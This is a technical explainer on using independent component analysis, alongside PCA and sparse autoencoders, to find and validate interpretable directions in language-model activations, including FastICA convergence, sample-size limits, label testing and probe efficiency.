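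### Rare concepts and common ones

The same formulas show which concepts ICA is likely to find. Suppose a concept is present at a fraction $p$ of tokens and absent at the rest. The excess kurtosis of its strength is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$. As in the earlier calculation for PCA, the concept adds variance $p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the size of the shift.

| Share of tokens with the concept | Variance added | Excess kurtosis |
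|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 δ² | −2 |
| 21% | 0.17 δ² | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 δ² | 5 |
| 1% | 0.01 δ² | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 δ² | 995 |

PCA favors more common concepts than ICA does. A concept that is either present or absent has zero excess kurtosis when it appears in about 21% of examples, so a search by kurtosis can miss it completely.

Noise weakens the advantage of rare concepts considerably, so a rare concept has to shift the activation strongly when it occurs. If the concept accounts for a share $r$ of the variance along its direction and the rest is Gaussian noise, the excess kurtosis is multiplied by $r^2$. For a concept that occurs at 1% of tokens, the excess kurtosis is 95 without noise. It falls to 3.7 if the concept shifts the activation by five standard deviations of the noise, and to 0.009 if the shift is only one standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from zero even with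 a million activations.

### The FastICA algorithm

Kurtosis is a risky thing to optimize because it raises scores to the fourth power. A single score of 10 among 1,000 adds 10 to the average of $y^4$. It adds only 0.009 to the average of $\log\cosh y$, which grows roughly in proportion to $|y|$, so practical ICA usually replaces $y^4$ with a function $G$ of this kind. Hyvärinen and Oja measure non-Gaussianity as

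$$J(y) \propto \big(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2,$$

where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

The square matters because a non-Gaussian source can have a higher or lower average of $G$ than a Gaussian. For $G = \log\cosh$, the average is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.338 for a Laplace source, and 0.434 for a source that is always +1 or −1. Liu and Han write the objective as maximizing the average itself, which would steer away from heavy-tailed sources if taken literally. However, the algorithm they run can converge to sources with averages above or below the Gaussian value.

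That algorithm is FastICA, the most widely used way of fitting ICA:

1. Center and whiten the activations, and store the mean and the whitening matrix.
2. Choose random perpendicular unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ as starting points.
3. Update each vector with $w_j^+ = E[z\, g(w_j^\top z)] - E[g'(w_j^\top z)]\, w_j$, where $g$ is the derivative of $G$. For $\log\cosh$, this is $\tanh$.
4. Stack the new vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, and replace it with $(W W^\top)^{-1/2} W$.
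5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every vector has stopped turning.

Step 4, the joint decorrelation, makes the vectors perpendicular again. Without it, several vectors could converge to the same source. It treats all the vectors alike, whereas an alternative method finds them one at a time and keeps each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

The update is easiest to follow with kurtosis, where $g(y) = y^3$. If a vector gives source $i$ the weight $w_i$, the new weight before rescaling is $\text{kurt}(s_i)\, w_i^3$. Two Laplace sources have the same kurtosis, so each step cubes the ratio between their weights. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees from the first source, the vector is 23 degrees away after one step, 4.3 degrees after two and 0.02 degrees after three.

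FastICA decides when to stop by comparing each vector with its previous version. The product $w_j^{\text{new}} \cdot w_j^{\text{old}}$ must be within a set tolerance of 1 or −1, since a flipped vector defines the same axis. Liu and Han use a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, which means a vector has turned by less than about 0.8 degrees. The standard rule applies the tolerance to the vector that turned most.

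### What ICA leaves undetermined

Doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves every activation unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. Software fixes the scale by giving each source variance 1, but the sign remains arbitrary. The order is also arbitrary, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order. Unlike PCA, ICA has no natural first component, so "the first ten ICA components" is undefined until someone chooses an order, such as decreasing kurtosis.

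Results also vary with the random starting vectors. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, compared two runs on the same data and found that a large proportion of the components from one run correlated strongly with exactly one component from the other. This check is easy to do, and components without a clear match are less trustworthy.

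The limit of $d$ components is a bigger problem. If a model stores more than $d$ concepts, no invertible matrix can separate them all, so some components have to mix several concepts. ICA Lens suggests in *Future projects* that fitting ICA separately to different collections of text could get around this limit, since each collection may bring out different directions.

### Word embeddings

ICA had early success with word embeddings. Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional embeddings, mostly on news text, and fitted 512 components. On most components, most words scored near zero and a small group scored far from zero in one direction. On one component, for example, this group was the surnames of famous people called David. About 360 components were one-sided by their criterion, and they suspected that the rest were mostly noise. ICA returns as many components as the user requests, whether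 or not the data contain that many sources.

Multiplying two components' scores also picked out words related to both. In embeddings trained on fiction, one component was high for words about sound and another for words about animals. Their product was high for "growl", "barking" and "purr". The product of the sound and horse components was high for "hooves" and "whinny".

Musil and Mareček tested whether the components were coherent by showing GPT-3.5 four words that scored high at one end of a component, plus an intruder, and asking it to pick out the intruder. GPT-3.5 succeeded for 467 of the 1,024 component ends with ICA and 274 with PCA, while guessing would succeed for about 205. Most components seem to mean something at only one end, so about half is the best result one could hope for.

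Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira found in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) that a few components could often describe a word. "Ferrari" scored high on one component for cars and another for Italian things, and "Kurosawa" on components for film and Japan. They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Many components matched across languages, such as those for ships, plants and first names. They used translations only to pair up the components and check the match.

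PCA components aligned much less well than ICA components under the same matching, so the search for the best pairing can't alone explain the result, even though it makes any two sets of components look somewhat alike. ICA components of contextual embeddings from BERT, an early transformer, also aligned with those of ordinary word embeddings.

However, these components are not fully independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the average product of squared scores, $E[s_i^2 s_j^2]$, which is 1 for independent components with variance 1. It was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, and 0.99 for the dishes component and one about philosophers and astronomers. The dependence that ICA failed to remove often reflected a real association between topics. For example, the words that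 contributed most to the link between a Greek component and a component for gods were names that belong to both, such as Demeter and Hephaestus.

### Making ICA converge on language models

Activations from large models are harder to fit than word embeddings. They are wider, and they contain the massive activations that also distort PCA. A few components may keep turning long after the others have settled, which under the standard rule is enough to reject a whole layer. Liu and Han changed three things:

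- They scale every activation to length 1 before centering and whitening.
- If the strict rule fails, they accept a layer when the 95th percentile of the components' changes is below the tolerance. They keep the components that are still moving but mark them as unstable.
- If that fails too, they halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers they could accept with one million activations per layer, before any halving.

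| Activations | Strict rule | Strict rule, then 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Scaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

Scaling and a looser rule together raise the number of passing layers from 2 to 10. Scaling accounts for most of the gain, since it raises the number from 2 to 8 under the strict rule. In a layer with 768 components, the looser rule allows about 38 unstable ones. That seems reasonable for exploration, as long as nobody bases a claim on a component marked unstable.

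Halving the number of components has a less obvious drawback. To fit $k$ components, standard FastICA software first keeps only the $k$ principal components with the most variance, although ICA is supposed to avoid selecting by variance. A refit with 384 components therefore discards half of GPT-2 Small's dimensions and loses any concept confined to them.

In all three models that Liu and Han studied, scores along random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero. Scores along SAE decoder directions had higher excess kurtosis, and scores along ICA components had the highest. ICA searches for non-Gaussian scores, so its high kurtosis mainly confirms that the fitting worked. The SAE result is more informative, because SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis directly. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, though, because it uses ICA's reading vectors but the SAEs' writing vectors. Projecting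 onto a writing vector also picks up overlapping concepts, which tends to make the scores more Gaussian.

The highest-kurtosis components usually needed only a few tokens of context to respond. One in an early layer of GPT-2 Small, with an excess kurtosis of 298, responded to the word "after". This fits the bias towards rare, strong signals, and it means ranking by kurtosis will tend to put single words and set phrases ahead of broader concepts. People who inspected randomly chosen components could give most of them a usable label.

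### Too few activations

ICA can converge and still overfit the sample. Särelä and Vigário (2003) warn in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that it produces spurious spike-like signals when there are too few samples or too much noise.

An extreme case with 500 activations of width 768 shows why. After centering, the activations span at most 499 dimensions. If they do span 499, whitening places the 500 points at equal distances from one another whatever the texts were, so all information about the model is lost. Yet for every activation there is still a direction along which it scores $\sqrt{499} \approx 22.3$ and each of the others scores about −0.045. The excess kurtosis along that direction is about 495, higher than that of the "after" component. Using $\log\cosh$ instead doesn't help, because its average along that direction is about 0.04, which is much further from the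 Gaussian value of 0.375 than the Laplace average is.

Convergence doesn't rule this out. With only 1,000 activations per layer, scaled to length 1, Liu and Han's fits passed the strict rule in 9 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. With 3,000 activations they passed in 5, and with a million in 8. The smallest sample had hardly more activations than dimensions, so spurious spikes should be most common there and easiest to converge on, though some of its components may be real.

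The number of activations ICA needs depends on how non-Gaussian the data are. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied artificial $d$-dimensional data that were Gaussian in every direction except one. They proved that FastICA, started at random, needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find that direction. The best computationally efficient methods need only about $d^2$. In simulations with $d^2$ samples, FastICA's estimate was no closer to the right direction than a random guess.

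For GPT-2 Small, $d^2$ is about 590,000 and $d^4$ is about 350 billion, so a million activations lies between them. These are growth rates, not exact requirements, and real data can be much easier. On patches of natural images, which are strongly non-Gaussian, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA recovered a direction with on the order of $d^2$ samples. Language-model activations also contain strongly non-Gaussian directions, which may be why a million activations seems to work. For Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, $d^2$ is about 5.3 million, so a million activations is fewer than $d^2$.

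The practical test is to compute each component's kurtosis on activations not used in the fit. A spike that depends on one training activation disappears, while a component for "after" should still have high kurtosis. Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting also helps, as Hyvärinen and Oja recommend, but it carries the same risk as halving the number of components.

### Weekdays on a circle

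More data doesn't help when a concept has no natural axes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped similar SAE features and examined the part of the activation that each group reconstructed. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that those models use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

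Seven equally spaced points on a circle have the same variance in every direction, so PCA can't choose axes for them. They also have the same excess kurtosis in every direction, −1.5, so ICA by kurtosis can't choose axes either. If only a fraction $p$ of tokens are days of the week and the rest sit at the center, the excess kurtosis is still equal in every direction, at $1.5/p - 3$, which is 147 when $p$ is 1%. ICA may therefore pick out the plane of the circle as highly non-Gaussian and return two components within it, at an angle that depends on the sample. A component might separate Monday and Tuesday from Thursday and Friday in one fit, and separate different days in the next.

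Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between two axes across all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing the score on one axis reduces uncertainty about the score on the other. ICA looks for the same minimum, so the index measures the dependence that would remain after a perfect ICA of the plane. It would be 0 for two independent sources, and it was about 0.95 bits for the weekdays.

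The dependence between the scores also makes the circle detectable. In the idealized case with 1% weekday tokens, the average product of squared scores is 50 however the axes are rotated, compared with 1 for independent scores. When two ICA components have such a high value, it is worth plotting them together before naming either one.

### When concepts depend on each other

Ordinary concepts break the independence assumption too. For example, a text about Greece is more likely than average to mention gods. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when the ICA model doesn't hold, the algorithm still finds the most non-Gaussian directions it can, which is known as projection pursuit. Those directions may be interesting, but they are no longer guaranteed to match the underlying sources.

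Whitening makes some error unavoidable when concepts are correlated, because it forces the component scores to be uncorrelated. If the strengths of two concepts have a correlation of 0.6, two uncorrelated components can't match both exactly. At best, each component has a correlation of 0.95 with its concept, or one matches perfectly and the other reaches only 0.8. The error is small for mild correlations, which may be why ICA gives readable components even though its independence assumption is false.

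Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, drop the assumption. They treat concepts as hidden variables, such as tense or topic, that can depend on each other in any way and together generate the text. For a context $x$, they argue that the representation $f(x)$ from which a model predicts the next token is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A \begin{pmatrix} \log p(z_1 \mid x) \\ \vdots \\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x) \end{pmatrix} + b,$$

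where each entry lists the log-probabilities of the possible values of concept $z_i$, given the context. This is still a linear mixture, but what the model mixes is now its evidence about each concept.

The result holds under three conditions. The output vectors for different tokens must span the whole space. The context must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. Replacing one next token with another must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The second condition seems the most doubtful for language, because the first few words of a text often leave its topic and tone unclear, and sometimes even the sense of a word.

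Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) chooses among the many possible unmixings by assuming that few concepts are active at once, rather than that concepts are independent. The values it recovers are log-probabilities, where 0 means certainty, so pushing them towards zero would make every concept present. ConCA therefore applies the sparsity penalty after an approximate exponential, which turns the values back into something like probabilities. Otherwise it works much like an SAE, with a normalization step in place of the usual activation function. It can have more components than the activation has dimensions.

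Liu and colleagues trained ConCA on 200 million tokens and tested it on five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 27 concepts, they compared its components with scores from linear classifiers trained on word pairs that differ in one concept. The best version reached average correlations of roughly 0.70–0.80, compared with roughly 0.60–0.70 for SAEs. The measure probably favors ConCA, because most SAE features can't go below zero and therefore can't vary with a classifier's score in both directions. The experiments included no ICA baseline, so they don't show whether dropping the independence assumption recovers concepts that ICA would miss.

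## Checking what a component means

PCA and ICA return directions without names. A person or a language model supplies the name, usually after reading the texts that score highest. Such a label is a hypothesis about which texts will score high, so we can test it on texts that played no part in suggesting it. A sensible order of work is:

1. Read examples with the highest scores, middling scores, scores near zero, and scores of the opposite sign.
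2. Propose a label for one end of the component, specific enough to predict new scores.
3. Write prompts that should activate the component, and close variants that should not.
4. Refit the components on new data, and check that a matching component appears and that the label still fits it.
5. Change the component's score while the model runs, and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

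The first four steps concern what makes the component active. Only the last tests what the model does with it.

### From examples to a tested label

Labelling a component from only its highest-scoring examples can make the label too narrow. Liu and Han tracked the score of one component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small across a sentence about a visit to a bank. The score rose at "bank" and stayed up around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Someone who saw only the peak might label the component "the word *bank*", but "financial context" fits better.

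The most useful prompts differ only in what the label describes. This table shows three of Liu and Han's tests in GPT-2 Small. The sign only indicates which end of the component the label applies to.

| Label | Should activate | Score | Should not activate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | "The puppy ran after the ball." | −22.7 | The same sentence with "through" | 1.5 |
| Gaming language | A warning about a tank that "does not kite" | 16.4 | The same warning about a manager who doesn't delegate | −0.3 |
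| Scientific research, citation | A reference-list entry for a well-known paper | −16.0 | An ordinary sentence about the same paper | 0.1 |

The citation test is weaker than the other two because it changes the wording, punctuation and format at once. It rules out the label "mentions a scientific paper" but not several others. A second annotator later narrowed the label to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

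### How much context a component needs

Some components respond to a single word and others to something much earlier in the text. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens the model must be given before a component responds. They take the component's strongest examples, typically about 20, and give the model only the last token of each, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The component has recovered when it is again among the 15 components with the largest absolute scores at the last token and has its original sign. The ERF is the average number of tokens needed for recovery. If three examples recover at 1, 2 and 6 tokens, the ERF is 3.

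The "after" component has an ERF of 1.0 and the gaming component 3.2. A component in Gemma 2 2B that responds when the text refers back to one of two recently introduced alternatives has an ERF of 8.6. Components that need only one token dominate the early layers, while those with the longest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers. To test a label for a long-range component, the annotator also needs to remove earlier text step by step and check when the component stops responding.

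The measure is rough. It can't distinguish a component that needs 12 tokens from one that needs 500, and the cutoff of 15 is arbitrary. A one-token text also puts the target token in first position, where massive activations are common, so a component might fail there for reasons unrelated to context. ICA Lens lists testing the ERF's robustness as future work.

### What kurtosis says about meaning

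In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to have shorter receptive fields, with rank correlations from −0.41 to −0.50. This helps explain why high-kurtosis components seem so readable, because when a component responds to one word, readers can see that word in every top example.

ICA components have higher kurtosis than SAE features, but that reflects what FastICA optimises and doesn't make them more meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of only 0.15 or 0.24 (the paper gives both figures) between an SAE feature's kurtosis and how well a language model could explain the feature. The correlation for variance was 0.02.

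Very low kurtosis is more informative. Liu and Han list the kurtosis of 150 randomly chosen components and how confidently annotators could label them. Only one of the ten components with an excess kurtosis below 2 received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. So kurtosis is a reasonable way to discard components that are close to noise, but a poor way to rank the rest. A component in Qwen 3.5 2B with a kurtosis of 184 received only a low-confidence label, "Memorized string in code snippet", while one in Gemma with a kurtosis of 1.2 had a clear label, for a time phrase followed by an event or change.

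### The ICA Lens audits

A human audit covered 150 components, 50 each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each component, annotators labelled the end with the strongest example. They gave 127 high-confidence labels, 8 medium and 7 low, and could find no reliable label for the other 8. Given the sample size, these results are compatible with a true rate of high-confidence labels of roughly 78–90%. The sample included only components that had converged.

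A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts, scoring each label from 0 to 10, and found support for 121 and partial support for 6. This is good evidence that the labels predict scores on new text, but weaker evidence that two people would reach the same label independently, because the second expert saw the first expert's labels before writing the prompts.

Neither audit included PCA components or random directions, so we don't know how many of those would have passed. That matters because people find patterns readily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron and 82% of those that most activated a random direction, but in only 14% of the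 sets picked at random.

Random directions do so well because similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Liu and Han's protocol is much stricter than looking for a pattern in ten sentences, and random directions might well do worse on it. Until someone tests this, the audit supports the claim that people can describe most ICA components, but not that ICA finds more describable directions than PCA or chance.

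A fair comparison would mix ICA components, principal components and random directions, and hide from the annotators which is which. Including random rotations of the whitened activations would be especially useful because they share every step with ICA except the search for non-Gaussian axes, so any difference between their results and ICA's would be due to that search.

Checking a component also requires a baseline from a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on such models. Automated labelling often gave these features scores similar to those from trained models, especially in the larger models. A random transformer gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, so features for single words can appear without training. When Heap and colleagues drew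 a new vector for each occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. In Liu and Han's audit, 54 of the 150 components were mainly tied to particular words. Fitting ICA to a randomly initialised copy of each model would show how many such components depend on training.

### Automated labels in 2023

Human audits are slow, so researchers often have language models write and test the labels. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read five high-scoring text fragments and write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the scores, token by token, on five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is the direction's interpretability score.

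In preliminary results from 2023, PCA and ICA both seemed to perform poorly on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. About the first 30 of 2,048 principal components were interpretable, and later ones did no better than individual neurons. ICA didn't beat neurons either, but it was fitted on only about 65,000 activations, or 32 per dimension. The PCA result is also based on few components, because the tests covered only 40 to 150 directions per method and took the principal components in order of variance.

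ICA did better in the later paper, where Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to about 4 million activations from the residual stream. It was the best of the alternatives to SAEs that they tried. It scored about as well as the SAE in layer 4 and only slightly worse in the last layer. More data probably helped, but the change from an MLP to the residual stream may have mattered too. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the ICA fits came from standard software that often fails to converge on activations like these.

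Testing an explanation on a mix of high-scoring and random fragments can also mislead. In the preliminary residual-stream results, single coordinates appeared to do as well as SAE features. Some of those coordinates stayed high throughout any passage full of numbers, so an explanation such as "numeric values" could separate those passages from random ones without predicting which tokens scored highest. When the researchers tested the explanations on each kind of fragment separately, the SAE features did better. An explanation should therefore predict differences within a text as well as between texts.

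More recent work casts doubt on small differences in automated scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights held at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### The word intruder test

The intruder test, in which a reader picks out the one word that doesn't belong with a component's top words, needs no label. Musil and Mareček gave it to three people and to GPT-3.5. With ICA components of word embeddings, people identified the intruder in 42% of cases, compared with 31% for the embeddings' original coordinates. All three people chose the right word in 19% of the ICA cases and the same wrong word in 8%, compared with 9% and 12% for the original coordinates.

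GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček repeated each question with the words in five different orders and required three right answers to pass. A model would pass 20% of the time by chance if it picked one arbitrary word and kept it for every order, but only about 6% of the time if it guessed afresh for each order. PCA's 27% may therefore be further above chance than it looks, though ICA's 46% is still much better. GPT-4 passed 51% with ICA components, close to the practical ceiling of about half.

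For language models, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) replaces the words with five passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth activates only other features. The test draws examples from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so a feature that is coherent only at its highest activations gets a lower score. The same test would work for PCA and ICA components, testing the positive and negative directions separately. It still needs random directions as a baseline, because their top examples also tend to resemble each other.

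### Labels that change with the dataset

A label can pass every test on one dataset and fail on another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the Quora questions with the highest scores on one BERT neuron asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the neurons they studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

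This happens partly because the four datasets occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could distinguish them with high accuracy. The texts furthest along a direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset, and their shared topic may reflect that neighbourhood rather than the direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for directions that keep their meaning across datasets. They divided the sentences into five groups by neuron score and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though almost none would be expected by chance. Most meanings found in one dataset therefore don't carry over to all the others, but some do.

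Checking a new component means collecting its top examples separately from several sources, such as news, fiction, code and conversation, and writing a label for each source before comparing the labels. Pooling the sources first can hide differences in what the component responds to, because the source with the most extreme activations may supply all the examples.

### Refitting the components

Refitting with a new random seed shows whether the algorithm finds the same component again, and refitting on a new sample of text shows whether the component depends on particular documents. To match components across two fits, one can score the same held-out texts with both and pair the components whose scores correlate most strongly, ignoring sign. Component numbers can't be used for matching because they are specific to one layer and one fit, as the ICA Lens release for Gemma 2 2B notes.

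PCA has no random starting point, but its components can still change with the sample when two eigenvalues are close. For roughly Gaussian data, the sampling error of an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$. With 1,000 activations and eigenvalues of 5.0 and 4.9, the error is about 0.22, more than twice the gap. The two components may span a stable plane, but their directions within it are unstable, so any labels attached to them are unstable too.

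SAEs have the same problem on a larger scale. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The rate depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, and almost none when 256 could.

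Features that fail to reappear aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that these features were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. Different runs had produced different axes for the same subspace, as ICA must with the circle of weekdays. Most of the unstable features responded to rare surface forms of text and contributed little to reconstruction. ICA also favours rare, strong signals, so a component with high kurtosis still needs to be checked with a refit. If a component has no match in the new fit, the next step is to check whether a small group of the new components can together reproduce its scores.

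### Partial overlap with SAE features

Agreement between ICA and an SAE is a stricter check than a refit, because the two methods optimise different things. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE feature in the same layer whose writing vector was closest to the component's, measured by absolute cosine similarity. Most similarities were moderate. Among the audited Gemma components, the lowest was 0.09, the median example was 0.43 and the highest was 0.73.

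Such a search will always find some similarity by chance. The closest of 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.09 with any given vector. The lowest match is therefore no better than chance, while 0.43 is far above it. Even so, at a cosine of 0.43 the two vectors are about 65 degrees apart, so they are related but far from identical.

A component and an SAE feature can respond to the same thing even when the cosine between them is low. The "after" component had a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, but that feature was the most active one on the component's top example. A GPT-2 component labelled "Water, Removed" had a cosine of 0.10, and its nearest feature was inactive. A poor match means the SAE provides no independent support for the component, but the component may still be real, because SAEs differ so much among themselves.

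Closely matching a component to an SAE feature can reveal that the feature's label is wrong. The nearest SAE feature to a Gemma component labelled "female-centered narrative" had a public label about positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han tested the feature on a sentence about a woman's passion for books, travel, beauty and cheese, and its activation was 99.5. Changing the woman to a man lowered the activation to 77.0, and then changing the interests to cars, football and video games lowered it to 40.75. The public label looks wrong, but "female-centered narrative" also needs revising, since changing the interests had a larger effect than changing the gender.

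### Intervening on a component

To remove component $j$ from an activation $h$, subtract its score times its writing vector:

$$h' = h - s_j a_j.$$

With ICA, removing a concept with its reading vector instead of its writing vector can change other concepts. In the earlier example, a text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Subtracting twice the writing vector for "cat", (1, 0), leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is "happy" at strength 1. If we instead remove everything along the reading vector, (1, −0.75), we get (1.32, 1.76). The "cat" score is again 0, but "happy" has risen to 2.2, and any change in the output might be due to that rise. Liu and Han fit ICA to activations scaled to length 1, so removing one of their components also requires multiplying the subtracted vector by the activation's original length.

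A label should let us predict a particular change in the output before we see the result. Cunningham and colleagues removed an SAE feature that was active on apostrophes, and the token whose score fell most was "s", which often follows an apostrophe in words like "let's". They also found a feature in the last layer whose writing vector mainly raised the scores of closing parentheses. For features like these, the effect on the next token may be a better guide to meaning than the texts that activate them.

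The same edit along random directions serves as a control if it changes the activations by the same amount. Liu and Han's audits didn't include this step, so their labels describe when components are active, not what they do. Their separate intervention benchmark measures effects on probes. If removing a component changes nothing, the label may still be right, because the model may not use that information for the task or may also encode it along other directions.

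## Measuring probe efficiency

Probe efficiency measures how much of a concept a component holds, which a correct label doesn't show. A probe might need only one component to identify financial texts, or it might need twenty. Probe efficiency has no standard definition. Belinkov reviews probing papers that use accuracy, selectivity, description length or a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and finds that terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" often appear without a definition.

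Every useful definition of probe efficiency sets a limit, such as on the probe's capacity or the number of labels it trains on. Without a limit, a probe would do equally well on PCA and ICA. If we keep all the components, both methods transform an activation reversibly, so the component scores contain exactly the same information as the activation.

### Four budgets

Let $A(b)$ be a probe's held-out accuracy with budget $b$, let $A_\text{full}$ be its accuracy with no limit on that budget, and let $c$ be the accuracy of the best guess that ignores the activations. The share of the possible gain that the probe achieves is

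$$G(b) = \frac{A(b) - c}{A_\text{full} - c}.$$

Four budgets are in use:

| Budget | Definition |
|---|---|
| Dimensions | $d_\alpha$, the smallest $d$ for which some projection $\Pi$ onto $d$ dimensions satisfies $A_\text{full} - A(\Pi h) \le \alpha$ |
| Selected components | $k_q$, the smallest $k$ for which $G(k) \ge q$, using $k$ components chosen with labels |
| Labels | $n_q$, the smallest number of training labels $n$ for which $G(n) \ge q$ |
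| Bits | $L = -\sum_j \log_2 p(y_j)$, the cost of sending the labels $y_j$ to someone who already has the activations |

The tolerance $\alpha$ is a loss in raw accuracy, so how strict it is depends on the concept. If the full accuracy is 0.95 and guessing gives 0.50, a loss of 0.05 leaves 89% of the gain over guessing. If the full accuracy is 0.60, the same loss leaves only half of the gain. A threshold set as a share $q$ of the gain is easier to compare across concepts.

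### How many dimensions a concept needs

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) provide the design to follow for counting dimensions. They studied ELMo, an older language model, and BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. For each $d$ from 1 to 32, and for 64, 128 and so on, they trained a projection onto $d$ dimensions together with a small neural network that predicts the label from the projected activation. They kept the smallest $d$ that came within 0.05 of the best accuracy. The network can learn nonlinear rules, so poor accuracy is more likely to mean that the subspace lacks the information than that the probe is too weak to read it.

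As a control, they ran each task again with random labels. For part of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The table shows the results for BERT's layer 8.

| Task | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88% with 7 dimensions | 75% with 256 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 90% with 5 | 25% with 64 |
| Which word a given word depends on | 81% with 13 | 71% with 12 |

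Predicting part of speech takes 7 dimensions, while its control task takes more than 128 (the next size tested, 256, was enough). So the small number for real labels doesn't come from BERT's activations being low-dimensional in general. The last task is an exception, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect its control is too easy because it uses only three rules.

A probe's dimension count means little without its accuracy. In layer 12, the probe for random grammatical-relation labels needed only 24 dimensions, but it was right only 20% of the time, so there was little accuracy to preserve.

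Single neurons were a poor basis for the same information. Hernandez and Andreas removed BERT's coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt a trained probe's performance least. The probe needed more than half of the coordinates to stay within the tolerance. That is far more than 7, though it is only an upper limit on the number needed, because the search was greedy and didn't retrain the probe.

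They also tested whether BERT uses these subspaces, a causal check that few studies counting dimensions include. Removing a 3-dimensional subspace for verb forms from the last layer made the model worse at choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, but had little effect on its choice between singular and plural nouns.

### Why a yes-or-no concept always fits in one dimension

The dimension budget is uninformative for a linear probe on two classes. Such a probe uses a single direction no matter how wide the activation is, so $d_\alpha$ is always 1. With $K$ classes, a linear probe needs at most $K - 1$ dimensions.

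A linear probe that separates two classes uses only one direction, which *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) overlooks. In a model of width 1,024, it compares a full linear probe with one-dimensional constructions, such as a difference of means, for separating reasoning prompts from factual recall. Their accuracy and AUROC agreed to four decimal places, which the paper treats as evidence against an encoding that uses several directions. The match shows only that a simpler method found a direction as good as the trained one. Testing whether the concept occupies several dimensions would require a nonlinear probe or more than two classes.

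The component budget avoids this problem because PCA and ICA fix their directions before any labels are used. The best direction for a yes-or-no concept may then be a single component or a mixture of hundreds.

### Selectivity

The random-label control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorizing which word has which tag, so a high score on them is a warning about the probe. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

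$$\text{selectivity} = A_\text{task} - A_\text{control}.$$

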